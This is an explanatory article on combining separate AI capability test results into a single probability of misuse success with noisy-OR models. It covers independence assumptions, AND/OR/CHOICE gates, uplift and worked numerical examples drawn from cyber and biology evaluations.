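# Combining AI capabilities into one misuse estimate with noisy-OR models, and the independence they assume

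## What a combined misuse estimate is for

A combined misuse estimate is a single estimate of the probability that someone who tries to cause a particular harm with an AI system's help will succeed. Evaluators build it from separate findings about what the system can do. A noisy-OR model is one rule for combining them. It suits cases in which each of several capabilities could bring about the harm on its own, though not reliably, and it gives the probability that at least one of them does.

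Such a rule is needed because evaluators mostly test one capability at a time. A team that examines a new model before release may find several capabilities that would each help a malicious user toward the same harm, with no single result high enough to cause alarm. Whoever decides on the release still needs to know how likely that user is to succeed with all of them. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a testing firm's report on a 2026 OpenAI model, gives an average success rate of 59% on one suite of cyber tests. On a second suite, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. On a third, made up of short self-contained tasks, it solved 20 of 22 at least once. Neither adding nor averaging these numbers gives the probability that an attacker succeeds.

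### Why a list of thresholds does not give the answer

Developers usually judge such results against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to strengthening their safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, where capability serves as a proxy for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a definition from a policy that Anthropic has since replaced, in which reaching the threshold means that risk has meaningfully increased under the current safeguards and better ones are therefore needed.

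Thresholds tell a developer when to act, and testers can design evaluations around them, as Google DeepMind researchers do in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They also don't require a full model of every way harm might come about, which is extremely hard to build. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues want misuse thresholds to rest on expected harm, but even they choose a yes-or-no trigger for the lowest level of their proposed cyber scale. They reason that the line between a model that never completes a test attack and one that sometimes does is harder to dispute than any particular percentage.

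However, a threshold does not show how large the risk is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer who has not measured risk cannot know how much a safeguard reduces it. It also criticizes standard tests for treating capabilities in isolation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same organization, SaferAI, adds that a capability may be below the level of concern by itself but above it when combined with another.

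Reporting only whether a system crosses each threshold loses information. Suppose three tests each have a threshold of a 25% success rate. One system scores 24% on all three and another scores 1% on all three. Both fall below every threshold, so their reported results are identical, even though the first system is more dangerous.

Joining thresholds with "or" still treats each capability as either present or absent. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the "High" cyber level if it could automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. This makes the two capabilities alternatives, as a noisy-OR would, but a model that narrowly missed both would not reach High. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold instead depends on additional expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same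 model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

### From capability to harm

In risk management a dangerous capability is a hazard, meaning a source of risk, and a harm is the damage that actually follows. A risk model lays out the steps between the two and puts numbers on them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accordingly count capability scores among the inputs of such a model; its output has to be in units of likelihood and harm. One short version of the chain, which Murray and colleagues cite from Wisakanto and colleagues, has three links:

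P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". Murray and colleagues use four factors: how many actors would try, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Anterola and colleagues combine the first two into the total number of attempts, N. The expected harm from one type of attack is then N × P × h, where P is the probability of success and h is the harm per success.

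A noisy-OR supplies only P. The number of people who try and the damage they do need separate estimates. P also depends on the actor, so the evaluator has to specify one before estimating it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an actor's money, skills, equipment and access to rungs already in place on a ladder, to which AI adds more. The same help from AI may be enough for a well-equipped laboratory but leave a novice far short.

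Some attempts would succeed without any AI. The risk without AI is the baseline, and the increase that AI assistance causes is the uplift. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues allow the baseline attacker an AI system, but only one that could not solve even the easiest of the report's benchmark tasks. They divide uplift into a higher chance that an attack succeeds (efficacy uplift), a larger number of attacks (volume uplift), and the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims (target uplift).

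Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year, that 2% succeed and that each success costs $1 million. The baseline expected loss is $2 million a year. With AI, they make 150 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the expected loss to $4.5 million, an uplift of $2.5 million. If the number of attempts had stayed at 100, the higher success rate would have added only $1 million, so an evaluator who looked only at the probability of success would miss the other $1.5 million.

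When a study reports uplift as a ratio, the baseline needs to be reported too. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. An odds ratio of 4.7 would put the AI group's success rate at about 4.5% if 1% of the internet group had succeeded, and at about 34% if 10% had.

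### Union, independence and sufficiency

The probability theory behind a combined estimate is short, and an everyday case covers most of it. A train runs late on 30% of days and a connecting bus on 50%. The days on which both run late are the intersection of the two events, and the days on which at least one does are their union. For any two events X and Y,

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

because adding the two rates counts the shared days twice. The conditional probability P(Y | X) is the share of X days that are also Y days, or P(X and Y) divided by P(X). If it equals plain P(Y), the events are independent: news that the train is late tells a passenger nothing about the bus. Both then run late on 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of days, and at least one on 65%.

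If snow causes every train delay and always delays the bus too, both run late on 30% of days, and at least one runs late on only 50%. If the two were never late on the same day, the union would be 80%. The train is late on 30% of days and the bus on 50% in all three cases. A combined misuse estimate is also a union, and capabilities that rest on a common skill are correlated, as the train and bus delays are when snow causes both.

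Whether a union is the right thing to compute depends on how each capability contributes to the outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome happens whenever it holds. Murray and colleagues break the success of an attack down into necessary and sufficient components. This breakdown determines whether to combine them with an AND gate (all parts must succeed), an OR gate (any one is enough) or a CHOICE gate (any one is enough, but the actor can try only one). The noisy-OR models capabilities that are each sufficient without the others, but only some of the time. The sufficiency probability of capability i, written p_i, is the chance that it produces the outcome when it is present and the actor uses it. This probability depends on the actor, because a capability may be enough for an expert with equipment and of little use to a beginner.

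Modelers often draw these relations as a Bayesian network. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it directly. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. If each of these is either high or low, the table for the attack has eight rows. A noisy-OR fills in such a table from one number per cause.

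The arrows missing from the network matter as much as the ones drawn. If no chain of arrows leads from one node to another, and no third node feeds both, the network treats the two as independent, whether or not the modeler considered if they are. Touzet and colleagues warn that the graph's structure is itself a strong assumption and is hard to validate fully.

### Two meanings of "partial capability"

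Test reports often show that a system has only partial capability. This can mean that it completes the whole task on some attempts and fails on the rest, or that it completes only part of the task. A noisy-OR model can use the first kind of result but not the second.

A simulation from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how easily the two are confused. The simulation is a 32-step attack on a fictional company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, and Anterola and colleagues list no full completion in its ten attempts.

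Mythos Preview's 3 complete runs in 10 give a figure of the right form for a sufficiency probability, but Opus 4.6's 16 out of 32 steps does not. Entering the latter as 50% would imply that Opus 4.6 takes over the network in half its attempts, when it never did so in ten. Its true success rate could still be above zero, since a model with a 26% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps is also unsuitable as an input, because it mixes three complete runs with seven that must have averaged about 18 steps.

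CSIS discusses a similar pair of findings in biology. Alongside the protocol-writing study, it cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that mid-2025 frontier models had no significant effect on the completion of multistage work. A higher rate of good protocols does not necessarily mean a higher rate of finished products, because people must also be able to carry out the laboratory steps.

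A system that can do only half of a job can still be dangerous if the actor using it can do the other half. The evaluator can then define the route as the system's part plus the actor's part and estimate the chance that the two together complete it. Otherwise the capability is one step among several and belongs under an AND gate. Murray and colleagues treat each step in their cyber models as either a success or a failure, and acknowledge that this leaves out partial success.

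A completion rate has the right form for a noisy-OR but may still be the wrong number to use, partly because it can go out of date in weeks. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run on a harder AISI network, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Those models ran without their safeguards against a small network with no human defenders, so a perfect score there is not the probability that a real attempt succeeds. It is also not a measure of uplift, because AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

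### Three routes to one harm

In an abstract example, a system has three capabilities, each of which opens a different route (A, B or C) to the same harm. A particular actor with known resources and full use of the system can try all three routes in one attempt, and success on any one is enough. Each route has a sufficiency probability of 20% (p_A = p_B = p_C = 0.2), which is the actor's chance of completing the route, not the fraction of it that the system can cover. The example ignores, for now, the actor's chance of success without the system.

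A threshold of 25% on each capability would flag none of the three capabilities. The evaluator needs the probability that at least one route succeeds. The three figures aren't enough to calculate it, because they give how often each route works but not how often two or three would work in the same attempt.

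## How the noisy-OR formula works

The noisy-OR fills the gap by assuming that each route succeeds or fails independently of the others. This makes the calculation short, and it is easiest to start with the chance that the harm does not happen.

### Deriving the formula

In *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model*, Srinivas (1993) explains the model as a circuit. Each possible cause of an effect has a line running into an OR gate, and the effect occurs if any line is on. The model is noisy because each line sometimes fails and delivers "off" even though its cause is present. A line never delivers "on" when its cause is absent, so an absent cause cannot produce the effect.

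If cause i has a sufficiency probability of p_i, its line fails with probability 1 − p_i. The output stays off only if the line from every present cause fails. When the lines fail independently, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances:

P(no harm) = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Only the causes that are present go into the product.

The harm may also come about through something that the model does not list. The probability of this is the leak, p_0. Modelers usually treat the leak as one more cause that is always present, which Heckerman and Breese (1994), in *A New Look at Causal Independence*, call a dummy cause. It multiplies the chance of no harm by 1 − p_0, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the noisy-OR formula:

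P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p_0) × (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

In a misuse estimate, the leak covers the actor's chance of success without AI, plus any AI-assisted route the evaluator left out. It equals the chance of success without AI only if the evaluator listed every AI-assisted route.

### The hidden success events

Heckerman (1990) draws the same model as a Bayesian network with three rows in *Similarity Networks for the Construction of Multiple-Fault Belief Networks*. For misuse, the top row would hold the capabilities that the actor uses. Each capability has one arrow, to a hidden event in the middle row such as "route A succeeds" or "route B succeeds". These events all have arrows to a single node in the bottom row, the harm, which is certain to occur if any of them does. All the uncertainty about whether a capability will be enough is therefore in the middle row.

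The graph has no arrow from capability A to success on route B, and none between success events. Heckerman defends these omissions with a medical example. A ruptured ectopic pregnancy can inflame the lining of the abdomen because blood collects there, and appendicitis can inflame it because inflammatory substances leak from the appendix. These mechanisms are physically separate, so whether blood collects is, to a good approximation, independent of whether the appendix leaks. An evaluator needs an equally specific argument that routes A, B and C are independent, and a skill used in all three would undermine it.

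The hidden events also need clear definitions. In *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (1993), Heckerman recalls asking a pathologist how much each of several drugs contributed to a patient's white-blood-cell count. The pathologist did not clearly understand these separate contributions and could not supply the probabilities. An event such as "the actor completes route A" is more concrete if the evaluator has specified what counts as completing it.

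### Henrion's two conditions

Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, gives two conditions for using the model:

1. Each cause has some probability of being sufficient to produce the effect when all the other causes are absent.
2. That probability does not depend on which other causes are present.

A capability that helps only in combination with another fails the first condition. The second condition excludes synergy, where having capability B makes route A more likely to work. It also excludes interference, which could arise if attempting route B left an actor with less time for route A.

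Taken literally, the second condition is slightly too weak. Suppose routes A and B each succeed on 20% of attempts, whether or not the other is available, but always succeed on the same attempts. The condition holds, yet an actor with both routes succeeds 20% of the time, while the formula gives 36%. The product is valid only if the successes are also independent of each other. Heckerman's 1990 version includes this requirement, since each success event in it depends neither on the presence of other causes nor on any other success event. The full assumption is usually called independence of causal influence.

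The independence assumption concerns only what happens once the actor uses the capabilities. Systems that are good at one task are often good at another, but this correlation does not affect the formula, which starts from a given set of capabilities.

Under both conditions, the evaluator has far fewer numbers to estimate. A full probability table for n capabilities, each present or absent, has 2^n entries, while a noisy-OR needs only n sufficiency probabilities and a leak. That means four numbers instead of eight for three capabilities, and 11 instead of 1,024 for ten. A slide from Koller's lecture *Independence of Causal Influence* reports that CPCS, a medical network with 448 nodes, has 133,931,430 parameters without such simplifications and 8,254 with them.

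### Does the shortcut give the right answers?

The drawback is that the probabilities for combinations come from the formula, not from evidence about those combinations. Henrion was able to compare the two while building a system to diagnose root disorders in apple trees, because a plant pathologist had given him the probability of late-season growth for every combination of three causes. The expert put it at 10% with none of the causes, 60% after a warm fall alone, 80% after late pruning alone, and 90% after both. A noisy-OR model that uses only the first three figures gives 91% for the last.

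That calculation needs an adjustment, because the expert's figures already include the leak. The 80% is the chance of growth when late pruning is the only listed cause, and some of that growth would have happened anyway. Henrion therefore divides each (1 − p_i) by (1 − p_0) before multiplying:

1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) = 0.91

Putting 0.6 and 0.8 directly into the basic formula would count the leak three times and give 93%. The slides *Building Decision Models* note that the two ways of writing the model are mathematically equivalent but require asking the expert different questions. Likewise, in human trials, the success rate of people who had an AI system counts those who would have succeeded without it, so it is a figure of Henrion's kind.

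One close match with one expert is weak evidence that the formula works in general. According to *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014), the noisy-OR and its graded version were a good fit for at most half of the probability tables in three real networks. An evaluator should therefore have a reason to think the formula's conditions hold for the capabilities being combined.

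### Solving the three-route example

Routes A, B and C each have a sufficiency probability of 20%. With no leak, and assuming that the routes succeed independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. This consists of a 38.4% chance that exactly one route succeeds, 9.6% that exactly two do and 0.8% that all three do. Adding the three probabilities would give 60%, which double-counts the attempts where more than one route succeeds.

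The formula also separates the two systems that looked identical when reported against a 25% threshold. If their test scores were valid sufficiency probabilities, the system that scored 24% on all three tests would give the actor a 56% chance of success, and the one that scored 1% would give just under 3%. In the second case, adding the three probabilities gives almost the same result as the formula, because two routes with such low probabilities rarely both succeed.

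Now suppose that the actor had a 5% chance of success without the system, and that the leak includes nothing else. The combined probability rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.512, or 51.4%. The uplift is 46.4 percentage points, slightly less than 48.8, because the actor would have succeeded anyway in some of the attempts where an AI-assisted route works.

### Adding more routes

Each new route adds its own probability multiplied by the chance that everything before it has failed. The gains therefore shrink as the list gets longer:

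| Number of 20% routes | Combined probability | Added by the last route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 36.0% | 16.0 points |
| 3 | 48.8% | 12.8 points |
| 4 | 59.0% | 10.2 points |
| 5 | 67.2% | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 89.3% | 2.7 points |

However, the total keeps rising with each added route. Fifty routes with a probability of only 2% each would give 64%. The result therefore depends on how finely the evaluator divides the routes. Someone who lists two minor variants of route A separately, and gives each of them 20%, moves from the third row of the table to the fourth, even though the actor can do nothing new.

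### Which numbers matter most

An evaluator will rarely know a sufficiency probability exactly, so it is useful to know how much an error in one of them changes the result. If route A succeeds, the harm is certain. If it fails, the harm can still come about through another route or the leak. Route A therefore makes a difference only when everything else fails, and the sensitivity of the combined probability to p_i is the chance of that:

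(1 − p_0) × the product of (1 − p_j) over all the other routes

In the three-route example, each one-point change in route A's probability changes the combined probability by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 points. If route A's true probability is 30% instead of 20%, the combined probability is 6.4 points higher, at 55.2%. This calculation is exact for an error of any size because the combined probability is linear in each p_i when the others are held fixed.

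The sensitivity can't exceed 1, so an error in one probability never causes a larger error in the combined estimate. Henrion shows that this holds for reasoning from cause to effect in Bayesian networks generally. But the combined error can be larger if the same mistake affects every route. If the evaluator's tests underestimate each of the three capabilities by 10 points, the true combined probability is 65.7%, and the estimate is 17 points too low.

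When the routes differ in strength, the strongest one matters most. With probabilities of 60%, 20% and 10% and no leak, the combined figure is 71.2%, and its sensitivities to the three probabilities are 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32, so it makes sense to spend the most testing effort on the first route. It also makes sense to prioritize safeguards on that route, because closing it off entirely would lower the total to 28%, while closing off the weakest would lower it only to 68%.

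### Harms that come in degrees

The basic model treats the harm as something that either happens or doesn't. Henrion sketched an extension to causes and effects with several levels, and Díez (1993) formalized it in *Parameter adjustment in Bayes networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate*. It is now known as the noisy-MAX, because the level of the effect is the highest level that any cause produces by itself. For the harm to stay at or below some level, every route has to stay at or below it:

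P(harm at most x) = the product, over all routes, of P(that route alone causes at most x)

Suppose each of the three routes has an 80% chance of causing no harm, a 15% chance of causing limited harm and a 5% chance of causing severe harm. The chance of no harm is again 0.8³, or 51.2%. The chance that no route causes severe harm is 0.95³, or 85.7%. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a 34.5% chance of limited harm, which leaves a 14.3% chance of severe harm. The chances of limited and severe harm still add up to 48.8%, but the evaluator can now see how much of that is severe.

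The levels have to be in order, and lesser harms do not add up to a greater one. In Henrion's version, three disorders that each do moderate damage to a tree leave it with moderate damage. That may be reasonable for a harm whose worst instance determines its level, but it describes financial losses poorly, because three limited thefts could add up to a severe loss.

Henrion compared the extension with his expert's figures, as he had with the basic model. For one symptom that depended on three disorders, five numbers replaced 18, and the largest disagreement was 0.15. A difference that large may be acceptable in a diagnosis that draws on many symptoms, but it would be a substantial error in a single estimate of misuse risk.

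### Where the model comes from

The idea behind noisy-OR is older than the name. Heckerman's 1993 paper traces it from I. J. Good's 1961 work on a causal calculus, through Patrick Suppes and J. Habbema in the 1970s, to Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983). Kim and Pearl do not use the term, but their main example has the same structure. A burglar or an earthquake can set off a house alarm, and the alarm stays silent only if neither sets it off.

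Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, lists "noisy OR gates" among a few standard patterns people use to think about causes. Many later papers cite his 1988 book instead. For example, *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* credits both the book and Good. Heckerman used the name "causal independence" for a broader family of models in which each cause contributes separately to the effect. The noisy-OR belongs to this family and combines the contributions with an OR, while another member, the noisy adder, sums them.

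Noisy-OR models have been used mainly in medicine, because a symptom often has many possible causes and any one of them may be enough to produce it. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (1994) describe in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* how their project first turned Internist-1, an older diagnostic knowledge base, into a network of diseases and findings that were either present or absent. The project then built CPCS, which uses the noisy-MAX because its diseases can be absent, mild, moderate or severe.

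In *Counterfactual diagnosis*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2019) later compared two algorithms with 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. Both algorithms used the same noisy-OR model of diseases. One ranked diseases by their probability given the symptoms and was 72.5% accurate, compared with an average of 71.4% for the doctors. The other ranked them by how well they causally explained the symptoms and was 77.3% accurate. These results show that a noisy-OR model can be good enough to identify the most likely disease. But a model can do that even when its probabilities are all somewhat too high or too low, whereas a misuse estimate is a single probability that has to be about right.

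### Explaining away

Diagnosis uses the model in reverse, reasoning from an observed effect back to its causes. Once the effect is observed, evidence for one cause makes the others less likely, a pattern known as explaining away. In Kim and Pearl's story, Mr. Holmes hears that his burglar alarm has gone off and hurries home. On the way, he hears a radio report of an earthquake and becomes less worried about a burglary. Earthquakes don't make burglaries less likely, but this one explains the alarm that made him suspect a burglary.

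In the three-route example, route A has a 20% chance of success before the attempt. If investigators know only that the harm occurred, the chance that route A succeeded is 0.2 / 0.488, or 41%. If they then learn that route B succeeded, the chance for A falls back to 20%, because B's success fully accounts for the harm, so the harm is no longer evidence that A succeeded. If they learn instead that B failed, the chance for A rises to 56%.

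Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, prove that a noisy-OR with two-valued causes always behaves like this once the effect has occurred, with or without a leak. If the effect is known not to have occurred, the causes remain independent. Suppose an actor's decisions about whether to try route A and route B are independent. If the attempt fails, investigators who find out that the actor tried B learn nothing about whether the actor also tried A.

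This can mislead an evaluator who uses past incidents to check whether routes are independent. In the example, route A succeeds in 41% of all harmful incidents but in only 20% of those where route B succeeded. Success on one route seems to make success on the other less likely, even though the example assumes the routes are independent. To avoid this, the evaluator has to include the attempts that failed.

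## Deciding whether capabilities are alternatives, steps or complements

The noisy-OR formula gives a meaningful answer only if each capability opens its own route to the harm. If the three capabilities in the example are instead stages of a single job, the same 20% figures give a combined probability of less than 1%. The formula produces a plausible-looking answer from any list of probabilities, so the evaluator has to work out how the capabilities relate to one another before calculating anything.

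### The sufficiency test

The test is to imagine that the system has only one of the capabilities, while the actor keeps their own skills, equipment and ordinary tools. If using that capability could lead to the outcome, it passes. It passes even if it would be enough only one time in fifty, which is a sufficiency probability of 2%.

A capability that fails the test may still matter. The next question is whether the outcome could follow from using the system's other capabilities if it had every one except this. If not, the capability is a necessary step. If so, it is at most a complement, which achieves nothing alone but adds something in combination. It might make another route more likely to work, or be one of two capabilities that a route needs. The answers to both questions should exclude what the actor could do without the system, which belongs in the leak.

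| Enough by itself? | Could the outcome follow without it? | Role | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Alternative | A separate route under an OR or CHOICE gate |
| Yes | No | Only route | Its own sufficiency probability, with no gate |
| No | No | Step | An AND gate |
| No | Yes | Complement, or irrelevant | A model that allows for synergy, or none |

Whether capabilities are alternatives, steps or complements depends on which outcome the evaluator has in mind. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues work backward from the harmful event, splitting it until an expert could estimate each component. In their cyber models, an attack consists of tactics, which are stages that must all succeed, and some tactics break down into techniques, which are particular ways of completing a stage. A technique can therefore be enough to complete its stage but not the whole attack.

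Suppose capabilities A and B are two ways of completing the first stage of a job, and C is the only way of completing the second. Each works 20% of the time. The chance of completing the first stage is 36%, and the chance of finishing the job is 0.36 × 0.2, or 7.2%. An evaluator who treated all three as alternative ways of finishing the job would report 48.8%.

Murray and colleagues exclude a stage from the model if failing at it would not ruin the attack. The probabilities of stages under an AND gate are multiplied together, so including an optional stage that succeeds half the time would wrongly halve the estimate. They acknowledge the drawback that the model then omits optional things attackers do to improve their odds.

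### AND, OR and CHOICE

AND and OR gates are standard parts of fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace a system failure back to combinations of smaller ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety as the first large-scale use of fault trees. It also reports that experts do not agree on which kind of model suits which AI risk, so evaluators have no accepted standard for choosing between gates.

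For an OR gate with two independent inputs, Murray and colleagues use this expression:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

This is a noisy-OR with two causes and no leak, as multiplying out the formula shows:

1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

With routes A and B at 20% each, both sides equal 0.36. Combining this with route C in the same way gives 0.36 + 0.2 − 0.072 = 0.488, as before. Murray and colleagues simply call this an OR node. Misuse assessments that use the name "noisy-OR" are hard to find, if any exist.

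For necessary steps, they use the product rule. With three steps it is

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2 succeeded)

If each of these is 20%, the result is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The rule does not require the steps to be independent, because each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. So Murray and colleagues ask their experts to estimate each tactic's chance of success assuming the previous one succeeded. If success on step 1 raised the chances of the other two to 50% each, the result would be 5%. The OR expression, by contrast, is correct only for independent inputs.

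The same care is needed when an actor has to repeat a step. Murray and colleagues note that an attacker who has found a method that works can often reuse it, so later repetitions are more likely to succeed. They ask for one probability for all uses of the tactic in the attack. Suppose a step has to succeed three times, with an 80% chance the first time and 95% after that. The chance of all three succeeding is 72%. Treating the repetitions as independent, each with an 80% chance, would give 51%.

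A CHOICE gate applies when any route would be enough but the actor can try only one. The result is an average of the sufficiency probabilities, weighted by how likely the actor is to pick each route:

P(harm) = w_A × p_A + w_B × p_B + w_C × p_C

The weights w add up to 1. With three 20% routes, the answer is 20% whichever one the actor picks. If the routes differ, it depends on how well the actor chooses:

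| Gate | Three capabilities at 20% | Capabilities at 60%, 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| CHOICE, actor picks the best route | 20% | 60% |
| CHOICE, actor picks at random | 20% | 30% |
| AND | 0.8% | 1.2% |

In the first column, the OR result is 61 times the AND result, so mistaking one gate for the other distorts the estimate far more than a moderate error in a probability would.

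The gate also affects which capability deserves the most attention. Under an AND gate, a ten-point improvement matters most at the weakest step. In the second column, improving the 10% step to 20% doubles the chance of harm, whereas improving the 60% step to 70% raises it by only a sixth. Blocking any step completely reduces the chance to zero. Under an OR gate, closing the 60% route still leaves a 28% chance of harm. Under CHOICE, an actor who loses the 60% route can switch to the next best, which leaves a 20% chance.

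### What the actor can afford

OR and CHOICE both describe alternatives, and which one applies depends on the actor's circumstances. Suppose each of the three routes takes a month and costs $10,000. An actor with three months and $30,000 can try them all, so OR is the right gate. An actor with only one month or only $10,000 has to choose one route, so CHOICE is the right gate. An actor with enough time and money for two routes has a 36% chance of success, which is between the chances in the other two cases.

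Money and time are not the only limits, because a failed attempt can end the whole project. Say that the actor tries the routes one after another, and that each failure carries a 50% chance of arrest. The chance of failing on a route and still being free to continue is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the combined probability is

0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4² × 0.2 = 0.312

This estimate would rise to the OR result of 48.8% if failure never stopped the actor, and fall to the CHOICE result of 20% if it always did. An evaluator who does not know the actor's limits can report both figures as a range.

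A failed attempt can also make the remaining routes harder. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models assume a fixed defender, although a real cyberattack may last for weeks while both sides adapt. A defender who notices an attempt on route A may strengthen defenses against B and C. A well-funded actor could then try all three routes and still have less than a 48.8% chance of success.

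AI assistance can change which gate applies. One way AI may increase cyber risk, according to Jackson and colleagues, is by letting attackers do more in a given time. If a system cuts the time for each route from a month to ten days, an actor with one month can try all three routes instead of one. The chance of success then rises from 20% to 48.8%, even though each route's success rate stays the same. Tests that measure only each route's success rate would miss this increase.

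The evaluator also has to define an attempt consistently, because expected harm depends on the probability of success multiplied by the number of attempts. If 100 actors each try all three routes, the evaluator can count 100 attempts with a 48.8% chance of success and expect about 49 actors to succeed. Counting each try on each route gives 300 attempts with a 20% chance of success, or 60 expected successes. This total is higher because some actors succeed on more than one route. Either count is valid if harm is measured per successful actor in the first case and per successful try in the second. Multiplying 300 attempts by 48.8% would count the extra routes twice and give 146 successes.

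### Capability thresholds written as ORs

Some thresholds in developers' safety frameworks already contain gates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds that developers published in 2024 and 2025. Developers revise these frameworks, so later versions may differ.

In the OpenAI framework they cite, the Critical cyber level, like the High level, has two clauses joined by "or". A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

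Both levels are plain ORs. A plain OR is a noisy-OR with no leak in which every sufficiency probability is 0 or 1.

Evaluators who are unsure whether a model meets each clause can combine their estimates with the same arithmetic. If they are 40% confident that it meets one clause and 30% confident that it meets the other, and the two judgments are independent, the chance that it reaches the level is 58%. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. These figures are estimates of whether the model reaches the level, not of the probability of harm.

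Other developers structure their thresholds differently. Amazon's is an AND, because a model must help a moderately skilled actor both discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Microsoft's Critical level is an OR, but its clauses describe different people, a low-skilled actor who exploits major vulnerabilities and a well-resourced expert who develops new strategies against hardened targets.

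A yes-or-no threshold can have one clause about a low-skilled actor and another about an expert, since either finding is enough to trigger it. A noisy-OR could not combine the two clauses in this form, because its probabilities all have to describe the same actor. The evaluator would need a separate estimate for each.

Overlapping clauses are also harmless in a plain OR. A model that can run a whole cyber operation by itself can probably also find and exploit vulnerabilities, so it may satisfy both clauses of OpenAI's High level. It would reach the same level by satisfying only one. In a noisy-OR, the same overlap would raise the estimate.

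### Counting each route once

Listing a single 20% route twice under an OR gate raises the estimate to 36%, while listing a 20% step twice under an AND gate lowers it to 4%. Murray and colleagues avoid steps that could fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers. In some of their cyber models, they leave out the attacker's evasion of defenses, or assume it always succeeds, because the probabilities of the other stages already reflect it.

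An evaluator who takes routes from an existing list can easily introduce duplicates. According to Jackson and colleagues, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalog of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries. Two test teams may also report the same ability under different names.

To check for duplicates, the evaluator can suppose that the actor has tried route A and failed, and then estimate the chance that route B would work. The combined probability is always

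P(A or B) = P(A) + P(A fails) × P(B | A fails)

If A's failure means that B would fail too, the two entries are one route and the evaluator should merge them. The formula then gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 20%. If A's failure doesn't affect B's chances, they are separate routes and the combined probability is 36%. The routes can also partly overlap. If B's chance drops from 20% to 10% after A fails, for example, the combined probability is 28%.

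One common reason for an intermediate result is that two routes begin with the same step. Say that this step succeeds half the time, and that the actor can then finish in either of two independent ways, each with a 40% chance. Each complete route has a probability of 20%, so treating them as independent gives 36%. But if the first step fails, both routes fail. The evaluator should take the shared step out of the OR gate and count it once:

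0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32

Long lists of low-probability routes need the same scrutiny. Twenty routes with a probability of 5% each give a combined probability of 64%, which is correct if the actor has twenty independent ways to succeed. If the list contains only five independent routes, each listed in four versions, the correct figure is 23%.

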